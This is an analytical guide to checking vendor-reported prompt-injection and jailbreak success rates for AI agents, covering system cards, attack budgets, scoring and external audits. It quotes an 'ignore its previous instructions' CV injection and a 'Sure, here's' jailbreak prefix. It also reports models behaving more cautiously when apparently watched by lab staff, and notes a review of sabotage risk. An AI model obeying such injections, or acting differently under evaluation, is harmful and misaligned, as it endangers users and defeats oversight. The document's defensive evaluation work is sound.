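# Independent validation of vendor-reported security results for AI systems

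## What vendors report about security, and why outside checking matters

Companies that build AI systems, and companies that sell products to protect them, publish figures on how often attacks succeed. Buyers, insurers and regulators rely on these figures when they choose a product or decide what an AI system may do without supervision. The vendor usually designs the test, runs it and writes the report. Independent validation means someone other than the vendor determines whether a figure is correct and how useful it is to the people relying on it.

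### The attacks and the terms

Most of the figures concern two kinds of attack. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read on someone else's behalf. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter whose AI system scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The system may do so, and the candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's account.

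A jailbreak comes from the user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines it in a taxonomy of attacks as a direct prompt intended to get around restrictions on a model's output. For example, a model might refuse a user's request for a fake restaurant review. The user asks again, adding that the answer must begin with "Sure, here's". If the model now writes the review, the jailbreak has worked.

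Prompt injection is hard to eliminate because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text, and predicts the next piece of text from all of it. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers can prevent by telling the database engine which part of a query is only data. Language models have no such separation, and he thinks a complete fix may never come. He warns buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Vendors can reduce how often attacks succeed and how much damage successful attacks do, so it makes sense to report a success rate, though a rate of zero needs some explanation.

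Vendors try to lower the rate by training the model to ignore suspicious instructions and then putting safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists monitors that detect and block attacks, a sandbox that limits what the model's code can access, and pauses that require the user to approve a purchase or other sensitive step.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of attacks. This rate is easy to misread. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that it normally counts goals, such as getting the model to write one particular phishing page, rather than individual attempts. If a tester tries fifty wordings and one works, many studies record one success out of one, not one out of fifty.

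Model developers often publish these rates in a system card, a technical report that describes how they built, tested and released a model.

### A buyer and a zero

Suppose a company wants to buy an AI agent that reads employees' email, searches old messages and sends replies. The vendor reports in its sales material that 0 of 520 injection attempts succeeded and that the agent was "tested with external partners". The vendor does not name the partners, describe the attacks or say which version of the agent was tested.

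OpenAI gives an example close to the buyer's worry. A user tells an agent to deal with the overnight email, and a message from an attacker leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them out. The buyer wants to know how likely that is, and "0 of 520" looks like an answer.

### From test to published figure

A vendor's reported security result depends on a series of decisions about how to test and what to report. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, divides the work into defining objectives and selecting tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It also describes consistent practice as "only beginning to emerge", and for now vendors largely set their own rules.

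The vendor first chooses which configuration to test. An AI product is a model version plus its settings, tools, safeguards and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation). A well-meaning team tests whatever build is available, which may have fewer tools or tighter filters than the one customers get three months later. A team more concerned with its score can test several builds and report the best result. Something like this has happened with ability scores. *The Benchmark Trap*, a 2026 paper on AI evaluation, quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the team had "fudged" the results for the company's Llama 4 models "a little bit", using different models for different benchmarks. The same substitution would work in a security test.

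The attack set also matters. The email vendor's 520 attempts could be 520 separate ideas, or forty ideas in thirteen wordings each. They could also be old. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack without limit. Such a filter will score very well on a public collection of familiar phrases. The team may have picked that collection in good faith, because everyone uses it, or may have tuned the filter on it beforehand. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) likewise notes that people who design benchmarks may cherry-pick examples "intentionally or not".

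A badly chosen set of test prompts can also make a system look worse than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study and found many that no reasonable reading of the vendors' policies would forbid, including a request for tips on adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Answering the other nine lowers a model's score even though the model has done little or nothing wrong.

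The attack budget can matter more than anything else on the list. If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 39% in 50 attempts and 98% in 392. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. Its researchers drew 392 responses per prompt for their own method, had a scoring model pick the most promising one, and reported 89% success. They gave the rival method one final response per prompt and reported 31%.

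Plain repetition is a strong attack. The same group sent the 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes replies more random. Within fifty tries, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The earlier study had reported 31% for one try each, though with a different scoring system. Testing each attack once also takes the fewest resources, so a vendor with a release date can choose that method without meaning to mislead. But an attacker who can send another email tomorrow has no reason to stop after one try, and a vendor that wants to report a low success rate will know that too.

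Next, software usually decides which attempts succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight common scoring methods on identical responses. For Llama 3, one method gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while a human annotator put it at 5.0%. One of the methods graded responses from 1 to 5. Across the two models tested, counting a 3 or higher as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. Researchers have used the stricter cutoff in published work, so a vendor could adopt it in good faith, but it could also calculate both rates and report only the lower one.

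An automated scorer can get the total number of successful attacks nearly right while misclassifying many individual responses. In the same experiment, the annotator marked 48 of 1,040 responses as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58, but it missed 35 of the 48 and flagged 45 others. Scoring errors can also make a vendor's product look less secure than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit using 6,442 human-checked samples, found that automated judges tend to overstate how often attacks succeed. The email vendor must also decide whether an attack succeeded if the agent finds the bank statements and drafts the message but the user declines to approve it.

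Finally, the vendor decides what to publish. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) illustrates selective reporting with a team that runs three studies and publishes the one with a positive result. A more innocent version can happen in security testing. The email vendor may have run its 520 attacks, fixed what failed, and run them again until nothing got through. This is good engineering, but the final count of zero successful attacks then comes from attacks the team had already repaired the product against, so it is weak evidence about new ones.

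Where a vendor discloses a weakness also matters. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that Anthropic had disclosed weaker blocking of prompt injection, but not prominently. The disclosure appeared under a reassuring headline, so a reader who stopped at the headline would have missed it.

### Three questions to keep apart

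A buyer looking at "0 of 520" has three things to find out:

- Was the test sound?
- Does its result hold in live use?
- Who other than the vendor has confirmed it?

People often treat a good answer to one of these as an answer to all of them.

Suppose the email vendor's test was excellent, with varied attacks, persistent attackers and careful scoring. A month later, the vendor switches to a newer model and connects the agent to a shared calendar, where any outsider can add text by sending an invitation. The test no longer describes the product, even though it was sound when it was run. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, warn that such changes can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

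Live experience cannot replace a sound test either. If the agent has handled real mail for a year without a known incident, its defences may be good, but it may also be that nobody attacked it or nobody noticed an attack. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection in a significant way, so a quiet year up to that point would have been little evidence of how well any product's defences worked.

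An outside firm might rerun all 520 attacks and get zero again, which would give the buyer good reason to believe that the vendor counted correctly. But if the attacks were stale, the firm has only confirmed the result of a stale test. A firm that reads the vendor's methods without rerunning anything might notice that the attacks are stale but miss a bug in the testing software. People sometimes make the opposite mistake of assuming that a result is wrong because no outsider has checked it.

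The phrase "tested with external partners" relates only to who confirmed the result, and it gives little information even about that. The partners may have attacked the finished agent for weeks, or they may have supplied some of the attacks and never seen the outcome.

### Why vendors test their own systems, and why outsiders doubt them

Vendors have good reasons to test their own systems' security. Before release, often only they have access to the system. Their staff know which tools the agent can call, where the filters sit and what has failed recently, and an outsider would spend much of a short engagement learning this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, argues on these grounds that outside assessment should complement internal testing and cannot replace it. Rerunning a test properly may require a nearly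 identical model version and full records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts, and the Forum says this is often difficult to arrange. It adds that few outside organisations can yet do such work well.

Vendors also have a good reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of attacks that nearly worked would help future attackers. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny than exists today, but they accept that many security details are legitimately confidential. They propose showing those details to auditors under controlled conditions and publishing the conclusions.

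This is a strong case for in-house testing as a way to find and fix weaknesses. Such testing is much less useful to buyers, who must trust results from a company that earns money when the product ships. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a release date. They also describe groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and talk each other out of warnings. Both problems can occur without anyone lying. As a warning from another industry, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators relied too heavily on the manufacturer's certification of its own aircraft.

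There may also be a technical reason to doubt vendors' results. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 Scientific American article by Krywko, describes an experiment by the non-profit lab Transluce. Its researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the model appeared to be talking to. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, and the experiment was not specifically about prompt injection. Still, a vendor's own testers could get slightly safer behaviour than an outsider would, without intending to or knowing it.

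Outside assessment removes some of these problems but can introduce others. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, and Brundage and colleagues use those failures to show what can happen when an auditor gets most of its income from a few large clients. They also report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and that system cards sometimes don't name the outside evaluators. Lilian Edwards, a technology law scholar whom Krywko interviewed, described a proposal to seat auditors alongside a company's staff as a recipe for "cultural capture".

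Even so, outside checking is about to become more common. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post. Krywko found that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Until one does, a buyer who reads "externally audited" will have to ask what the auditor examined, just as the buyer of the email agent has to ask what the partners did.

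## Finding out what the reported number measured

Before checking whether anyone has confirmed a security figure, a buyer has to know what the figure measures. This requires eight details, which vendors rarely put all in one place, so the buyer usually has to collect them from a results table, its caption, the footnotes and the surrounding text.

| Detail | What to find | What a reader can't tell without it |
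|---|---|---|
| Surface | The way in: browser, coding tool, connector, desktop | Whether the test covered the route an attacker would take into this product |
| Tested configuration | Model version, settings, tools, system prompt | Whether customers get the system that the vendor tested |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on | Whether the model resisted the attacks or something around it blocked them |
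| Attacker | People, software or a fixed list, and the model they practised on | Whether a low rate comes from a strong defence or from weak attacks |
| Attack budget | Tries per target, time, expertise | How an attacker who keeps trying would fare |
| Unit counted | Attempts, scenarios or campaigns, and which ones the tester left out | What the percentage is a percentage of |
| Scoring rule | The event that counted as success, and who or what judged it | Whether some "failed" attacks still did harm |
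| Date | When the test ran and when the attackers wrote the attacks | Whether the result describes the current product and current attacks |

If a detail is missing, the reader can't draw the conclusion in the right-hand column and shouldn't assume the answer most favourable to the vendor, but the omission doesn't show that the test was bad.

### Reading the card for Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 is good to practise on because it supplies most of the eight details. In its most quoted result, prompt injections against agents that use a web browser succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and on 0.5% with them.

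Those two figures apply only to the browser. In coding environments, the rate was 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them. When the model operated a desktop through its graphical interface, the rates were 7.14% and 5.11%. Safeguards cut the browser rate by a factor of about sixty but the desktop rate by less than a third, so the browser result would badly mislead a buyer whose agent works on a desktop. The gap between surfaces can be wider. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that, without safeguards, 200 attempts against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment produced no successes, while on a desktop the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

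The effect of configuration is less predictable. The 31.5% browser rate is for Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts. With thinking off, the browser rate fell to 17.8%, but the coding rate rose from 7.03% to 17.44%. A buyer can't guess which setting is safer and has to find out which one the product uses.

The attackers in the browser test were professional red-teamers, people whose job is to attack a system to find its weaknesses. They developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, the previous model, and Anthropic then replayed those attacks on Opus 4.8 without adapting them. Anthropic warns that attacks found this way may miss weaknesses peculiar to the newer model. A later VentureBeat article comparing four developers' disclosures attributes the 31.5% to an attacker that "adapted in real time", which describes only the search against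 Opus 4.7. Reusing the attacks also affects the comparison between the two models, because Opus 4.7, which did worse at 40.0%, was the model they were developed against.

For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. The standard version of Shade found no successful attacks against Anthropic's latest models, so the two companies trained a stronger version against older models, using the same 40 scenarios as the later test. Because the attacker changed, the rise from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for Opus 4.8 in coding doesn't show that the newer model is weaker. Anthropic tells readers not to compare these results with those in earlier cards.

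Browser figures have the same problem. An earlier Anthropic post reported an attack success rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 without the extra safeguards, about a quarter of the later figure for Opus 4.8. But the two figures come from different tests. The earlier test used an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Models then became so good at resisting those attacks that Anthropic replaced them with harder ones on more complex websites. Opus 4.8 scored close to zero on the old test.

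A program inside each browser environment checked whether the injection had worked. Anthropic counted only injections that the model saw, so an attack on a page the model never opened counted as neither a success nor a failure. This rule is sensible because a model that never saw an injection hasn't resisted it. But a given user's risk of having their agent hijacked also depends on how often the agent reaches pages containing injections, which the 31.5% doesn't measure.

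It helps to write the result as a sentence that includes all of these details. For example, in tests that Anthropic reported in May 2026, Opus 4.8 with thinking and safeguards on obeyed 0.5% of the injections it saw in 129 browser environments, with ten tries in each and attacks that professionals had developed against Opus 4.7. If a reader can't complete such a sentence for a vendor's figure, the missing details are the ones to ask for.

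### Attempts and scenarios

In the same browser test, at least one of the ten tries succeeded in 81 of 129 environments (62.8%) without safeguards and in five (3.9%) with them. So a vendor could truthfully report either 0.5% or 3.9% for a single test of the protected model.

The first number is a per-attempt rate and the second a per-scenario rate. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds ten times in total, for a per-attempt rate of 10%. If all ten successes fall in one scenario, the per-scenario rate is also 10%. If the attacker succeeds once in each scenario, the per-scenario rate is 100%. The per-attempt rate alone can't distinguish a product with a serious weakness in one scenario from one that an attacker can break in every scenario by trying repeatedly.

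A reader also can't work out the success rate per attempt from the share of scenarios with at least one success, or the reverse. In the coding test, 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. If every scenario were equally weak, that rate would make at least one success in 200 attempts almost certain in each. But the successes were concentrated in 23 of the 40 scenarios, and all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 17.

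The choice of unit can change which model looks better. Without safeguards, 7.03% of attack attempts on coding agents succeeded against Opus 4.8, three times the 2.34% rate against the older Opus 4.7. But at least one attack succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios for Opus 4.8 and in 24 for Opus 4.7, so the two models are about equal by that measure.

The rate a buyer needs depends on the attacker. If one success is enough to do the damage and failed tries go unnoticed, the per-scenario rate is closer to the real danger. The per-attempt rate is more useful when the attacker gets only one or two chances, perhaps because somebody investigates after the first suspicious email. The per-scenario rate applies only to the stated number of tries, so an environment that withstood ten might not withstand two hundred.

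When there are few scenarios, a single one can change the per-scenario rate a lot. On the desktop, Opus 4.8 appeared to do worse with safeguards on, as its per-scenario rate rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. There were only 14 scenarios, and the whole increase came from one in which a single attack out of 200 succeeded. Anthropic reports no statistically significant change.

Contest rules can affect the count too. Anthropic and Gray Swan also ran a one-week bug bounty, in which outside red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking several models whose names they didn't know. The success rate is the share of all submitted attempts that succeeded, but each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model. Someone who failed thirty times and then succeeded would add thirty failures and one success, and couldn't use the winning attack again. The rate could therefore be low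 even if most participants eventually succeeded.

### Who gets the safeguards

Many companies build their own products on Anthropic's model through its developer interface (the API) instead of buying its finished products. According to VentureBeat, the 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, with their full set of safeguards, and the model comes without those safeguards through the API. If the email vendor built its agent on Opus 4.8 through the API and quoted 0.5% in its sales material, the figure would be for a product it doesn't sell. Unless the vendor has added its own defences, the figures without safeguards are a better starting point, though they still come from a different surface.

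Safeguards also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, again reported browser results for the previous model, Opus 4.8. The rate without safeguards was still 31.5%, but the rate with safeguards had dropped from 0.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. Anthropic had run the newer test with "auto mode", which combines two defences. Small detectors called probes inspect what the model's tools bring back and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. A classifier then checks the actions the model is about to take and blocks dangerous ones.

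Even a customer of Claude Cowork may not match either of the published conditions. Anthropic explains that Cowork always runs the probes, whether or not auto mode is on, so no Cowork customer has the set-up in the "without safeguards" column. The other column describes customers who use auto mode. Customers who leave it off have only the probes, and the browser table for Opus 5 has no figure for that set-up. Readers can't safely assume that probes alone would do nearly as well as probes with auto mode, because safeguards vary greatly in strength between versions. Anthropic reported that with Opus 4.5, the original safeguards lowered the browser rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones brought it to 1.4%.

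### Why four vendors' figures can't be ranked

A buyer choosing between developers would like to put their figures in order. VentureBeat collected what four of them had published by about the end of May 2026:

- Anthropic reported the rates for Opus 4.8 described above.
- OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email or file storage. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4-thinking, had scored 0.998.
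- Google published no injection rate for Gemini 3.
- Meta tested LlamaFirewall, a set of defences that developers can place around a model, on a public benchmark called AgentDojo. Attack success fell from 17.6% with no defence to 1.75% with two defences combined.

The first obstacle is that a higher OpenAI score is better, the reverse of an attack success rate. If the score is simply the share of attacks that the model resisted, a score of 0.963 means that 3.7% of attacks succeeded. GPT-5.4-thinking's score of 0.998 would mean a success rate of 0.2%. The difference of 0.035 between the scores would then mean that about eighteen times as many attacks succeeded.

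Suppose the buyer accepts OpenAI's 3.7% and ranks the vendors on their best published figures. Anthropic comes first with 0.5% in the browser, Meta second with 1.75% and OpenAI last. If the buyer instead thinks it fairer to compare the systems without their added defences, OpenAI comes first with 3.7%, Meta second with 17.6% and Anthropic last with 31.5%. The order reverses even though the products are the same. OpenAI's one score appears in both lists because OpenAI didn't report separate results with and without safeguards.

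Applying one rule for safeguards would not make the ranking reliable, because the attacks differ too. OpenAI used attacks it already knew about, which a developer has had the chance to train its model against, while Anthropic's red-teamers looked for new ones. GPT-5.5 could well do worse than 3.7% on Anthropic's browser attacks, and Opus 4.8 could well do better than 31.5% on OpenAI's connector attacks. The buyer can't tell from published results whether either is true.

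The tests also covered different things. A connector brings in a document or message, while a browser agent moves through pages that strangers control. Meta's figures measure the defences rather than a finished product. Together, the two defences stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. A company that puts the same defences around a different model, with different tools, could have an attack success rate far from 17.6% before adding them, and might not see the same reduction.

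Finally, the figures use different units. Anthropic's 31.5% is a share of attempts. The same browser test gave a per-scenario rate of 62.8%, and if Anthropic had advertised that rate, the buyer would have been comparing 62.8% with OpenAI's 3.7%.

Google can't be placed on the list, because a missing number is neither a zero nor a failing grade. In its Gemini 3 card, as quoted by VentureBeat, Google claims "increased resistance to prompt injections" compared with earlier models. This relative claim is hard to use, since a model that halves its predecessor's rate of successful attacks might have gone from 2% to 1% or from 60% to 30%.

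Anthropic published the largest number, 31.5%, but VentureBeat argues that it is the most useful one because Anthropic disclosed the surface, attempts and safeguards behind it. That seems right about the disclosure, but it doesn't show that the product is safer than its rivals. A buyer who rewards openness should judge safety separately.

### The newer cards

The card for Claude Opus 5 comes closer to a fair comparison because it includes several developers' models facing the same attacks. Anthropic reports 2.0% for Opus 5 on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, a number that is easy to misread. The benchmark builds on a public attack competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). It has 28 scenarios across coding, desktop and other tool use, in which the attacker tries to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or deleting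 files. The testers used 1,130 attacks from the competition, chosen because they worked on several models.

The 2.0% is the probability that an attacker succeeds against Opus 5 at least once in 15 attempts. The rate for a single attempt is 0.2%, so reading 2.0% as the share of attempts that succeed overstates that rate tenfold. The 2.0% must be an average of estimated probabilities rather than the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, because one scenario out of 28 would already be 3.6%. All the models ran with extended thinking, and the Claude models ran without additional safeguards.

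| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

GPT-5.5 is in both comparisons. It scored 0.963 on OpenAI's known connector attacks, while on the IPI benchmark an attacker with 15 attempts had about a one in five chance of getting through. These results are compatible because the two tests measured different things.

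This table supports a ranking far better than the four separate disclosures do, but it has limitations. Anthropic published its competitors' scores alongside its own, on a benchmark it had helped to build. The other developers' models ran in their publicly available form, possibly with safeguards, which if anything put the Claude models at a disadvantage. Anthropic also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but says the result isn't directly comparable, because that model was one of the targets in the competition that produced the attacks. The attacks were also a fixed set, and Anthropic warns elsewhere in the same card that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security".

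Opus 5 also took the tests that Opus 4.8 had taken. In coding, 0.56% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards, and at least one attack worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In the browser, 3.70% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and at least one attack worked in 11 of the 129 scenarios. With auto mode on, none succeeded.

The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on that last result. The zero is real, but it is for the model and auto mode together, with ten tries per scenario. Anthropic probably also reused attacks that professionals had developed against Opus 4.7, two Opus releases earlier, since the figures for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical in the May and July cards. When the July card came out, Anthropic was still setting up a bug bounty in which people would attack Opus 5 directly.

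Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model sold under two names. Fable has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and is available to everyone. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the IPI benchmark, so a buyer of Fable should check which version each test used. Anthropic also says that its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. Neighbouring figures in a comparison table may therefore come from tests that different people ran in different ways.

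Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it too shares its underlying model with a Mythos version. Its system card has its own section on prompt injection, which is listed in the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Buyers of agents that run on Fable 5.2 should take the figures from that section, not use Opus 5's 2.0%. Buyers of agents that run on GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 should likewise use figures for those models, because the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and the lack of one for Gemini 3, concern older models.

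### What to ask about "0 of 520"

The email vendor has disclosed almost none of the eight details. The buyer can send it these questions:

1. **How did the attacks reach the agent?** They could have been in the body of a new email, in an attachment, or in an old message that the agent found by searching. A test of one route leaves the others open.
2. **What exactly did you test?** The answer should name the model version, the system prompt and the tools. If the test agent had no permission to send email, it could not have sent anyone's bank statements, however badly the attack fooled it.
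3. **Which safeguards were on, and will we get them?** If the agent runs on another company's model, the buyer should also ask which safeguards come with the developer interface and which ones the vendor added.
4. **Who wrote the attacks, and against which system?** The buyer also needs to know whether the vendor had already repaired the agent against those same attacks.
5. **What is one of the 520?** It might be a separate scenario with a single try. It might also be one of ten tries at 52 scenarios, or a whole campaign of many emails.
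6. **How many of the 520 did the agent actually read?** If a spam filter removed 500 of them first, the agent itself faced only 20.
7. **What would have counted as a success?** The vendor should explain how it scored cases in which the user refused to approve the agent's email, and whether a person or a program made the decision.
8. **When did the test run, and what has changed since?** The model, the tools and the filters may each be different by now.

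Suppose the vendor answers fully. The 520 attacks were forty ideas, each worded thirteen ways, and all were in the bodies of emails. A mail filter caught 400 of them. The test ran in March, on a model the vendor has since replaced. The vendor's claim is now that an earlier version of the agent, tested in March, resisted all 120 hostile emails it read, which drew on at most forty ideas. The test gives no evidence of how the agent would have handled the other 400, which matters if the buyer plans to replace the vendor's mail filter with its own.

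## Finding out who checked the result, and on what terms

The email vendor's answers show that its claim covers only 120 hostile emails, all of which an earlier version of the agent resisted. The buyer still needs to find out what the vendor meant by "tested with external partners", because the phrase can describe very different arrangements.

| Validation status | What it confirms | What it leaves unconfirmed |
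|---|---|---|
| Vendor test only | That the vendor makes the claim | Everything else |
| Vendor test with an outsider's tool or hired attackers | That outsiders supplied some or all of the attacks | That the vendor ran them properly, counted correctly and reported every result |
| Methodology review | That an outsider read the method and formed an opinion of it | That another team running the test would get the same result |
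| Contracted evaluation with the outsider's own methods | How the system did in a test the vendor didn't design | The vendor's own figure, unless the outsider also reran that test |
| Government testing | How the system did in an agency's tests, if the agency publishes them | Often the result itself, because agencies publish little |
| Open competition | How often entrants succeeded under the contest's rules | How attackers would do without those rules |
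| Testing with no agreement | How the product that anyone can use responds | Anything only the vendor can see, such as which safeguard stopped an attack |
| Full audit | The vendor's claims and practices, to a stated level of assurance | Whatever the auditor took on trust |

The rows are not ranked. For example, a student who hijacks the finished agent without permission gives the buyer more information than a professor who read the test plan and approved of it.

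### What the outsiders did

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 belong in the second row. In the coding test, for example, Gray Swan's tool carried out the attacks, but the published 7.03% rate comes from Anthropic's own count. Gray Swan's involvement is a reason to think the attacks were strong, but it doesn't mean that Gray Swan vouches for the rate.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes three ways OpenAI uses outsiders. In what it calls independent evaluations, outside teams test a model with their own methods. For example, METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, measured how long a task GPT-5 could complete, and SecureBio ran a virology test on it. Both organisations work under agreements with OpenAI, so "contracted" describes the arrangement better than "independent". These tests produce new findings rather than checking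 OpenAI's own figures. They may also leave security untested, since even a thorough test of a model's knowledge of viruses wouldn't show whether a hidden instruction in an email can hijack the model.

OpenAI also asks specialists to try a model on problems from their own field. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel worked through biology scenarios on a version that refused no requests, and rated how much it would help an expert and a novice. Their ratings are informed opinion, and OpenAI distinguishes this exercise from red-teaming, in which testers try to break particular safeguards. A buyer who reads that "leading experts evaluated the model" can't assume that any of them attacked it.

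The remaining form is the methodology review, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model in areas such as biology and hacking, OpenAI staff retrained it as such a user might and measured the result. Few organisations outside the major labs have the equipment to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI gave outside assessors its methods and results and asked for recommendations over several weeks. It changed the retraining process in response, published which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

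This was a good review, because the assessors were involved early enough to change the experiment and readers can see where OpenAI overruled them. But no outsider did the retraining, so the assessors would have had little chance of finding a mistake by OpenAI's staff that didn't show up in the material OpenAI shared.

Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test some models before release, sometimes with deeper access than private testers get. Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting of this work is uncommon and limited, although the British institute publishes more than most. A buyer may therefore know that a government institute tested a model without knowing how the test went.

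Open competitions usually produce more public detail, but their rules affect the result, as they did in Anthropic's bug bounty.

Outsiders who test without an agreement can publish what they like, but the vendor can make testing difficult. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that companies can restrict the accounts a tester needs, and that many block certain requests. Some security research also requires breaking a company's terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for people who do such research in good faith.

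A label may even refer to a different kind of security. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are standards for how a company protects its systems and data, and auditors have long checked companies against them. Outside checking of weaknesses specific to AI is far less developed, according to Brundage and colleagues. If the email vendor's partner was its SOC 2 auditor, that auditor may have done excellent work without ever testing how the agent handles hostile emails.

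### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of two Anthropic reports show how much an outsider can learn without rerunning anything. The reports concern catastrophic risk, not prompt injection, but a reviewer could find the same kinds of fault in a security report.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model, given modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so.

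METR obtained the survey questions and asked how Anthropic had collected the answers. Five employees had at first chosen something other than the lowest-risk option. Anthropic went back to them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this a miscount in its original review, because Anthropic had treated a missing answer as a no. The lowest-risk option also covered any probability below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have had to choose the same option as one who thought it impossible.

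METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, but it still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported such automation. A press release saying "METR agrees with our conclusion" would have been accurate but would have omitted METR's main criticism. A buyer should ask separately whether a reviewer accepts the vendor's conclusion and whether the reviewer thinks the vendor's evidence supports it.

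It also matters which version of a review the buyer reads. METR wrote a second version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Its summary says METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and the miscount appears only in a footnote and an appendix. METR tells readers to prefer the original, but a less scrupulous reviewer might publish only the second version.

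METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 would secretly work against its users or developers. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and sent it a draft review. Anthropic revised its report, and METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR again agreed with the report's overall conclusion, but marked itself "uncertain" about one of the four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions from Anthropic's tests.

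METR also checked Anthropic's redactions, which an ordinary reader can't do. It read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It judged that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding, though it thought Anthropic could safely have released some information from one of them.

The same review shows the main weakness of the method, which is that a reviewer who only reads what a vendor provides will often depend on the vendor to mention its own mistakes. Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments, on how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems. The model's real performance was probably lower than reported. This error made the model look more dangerous than it was, but METR became slightly more inclined to suspect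 that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

### Four levels of assurance

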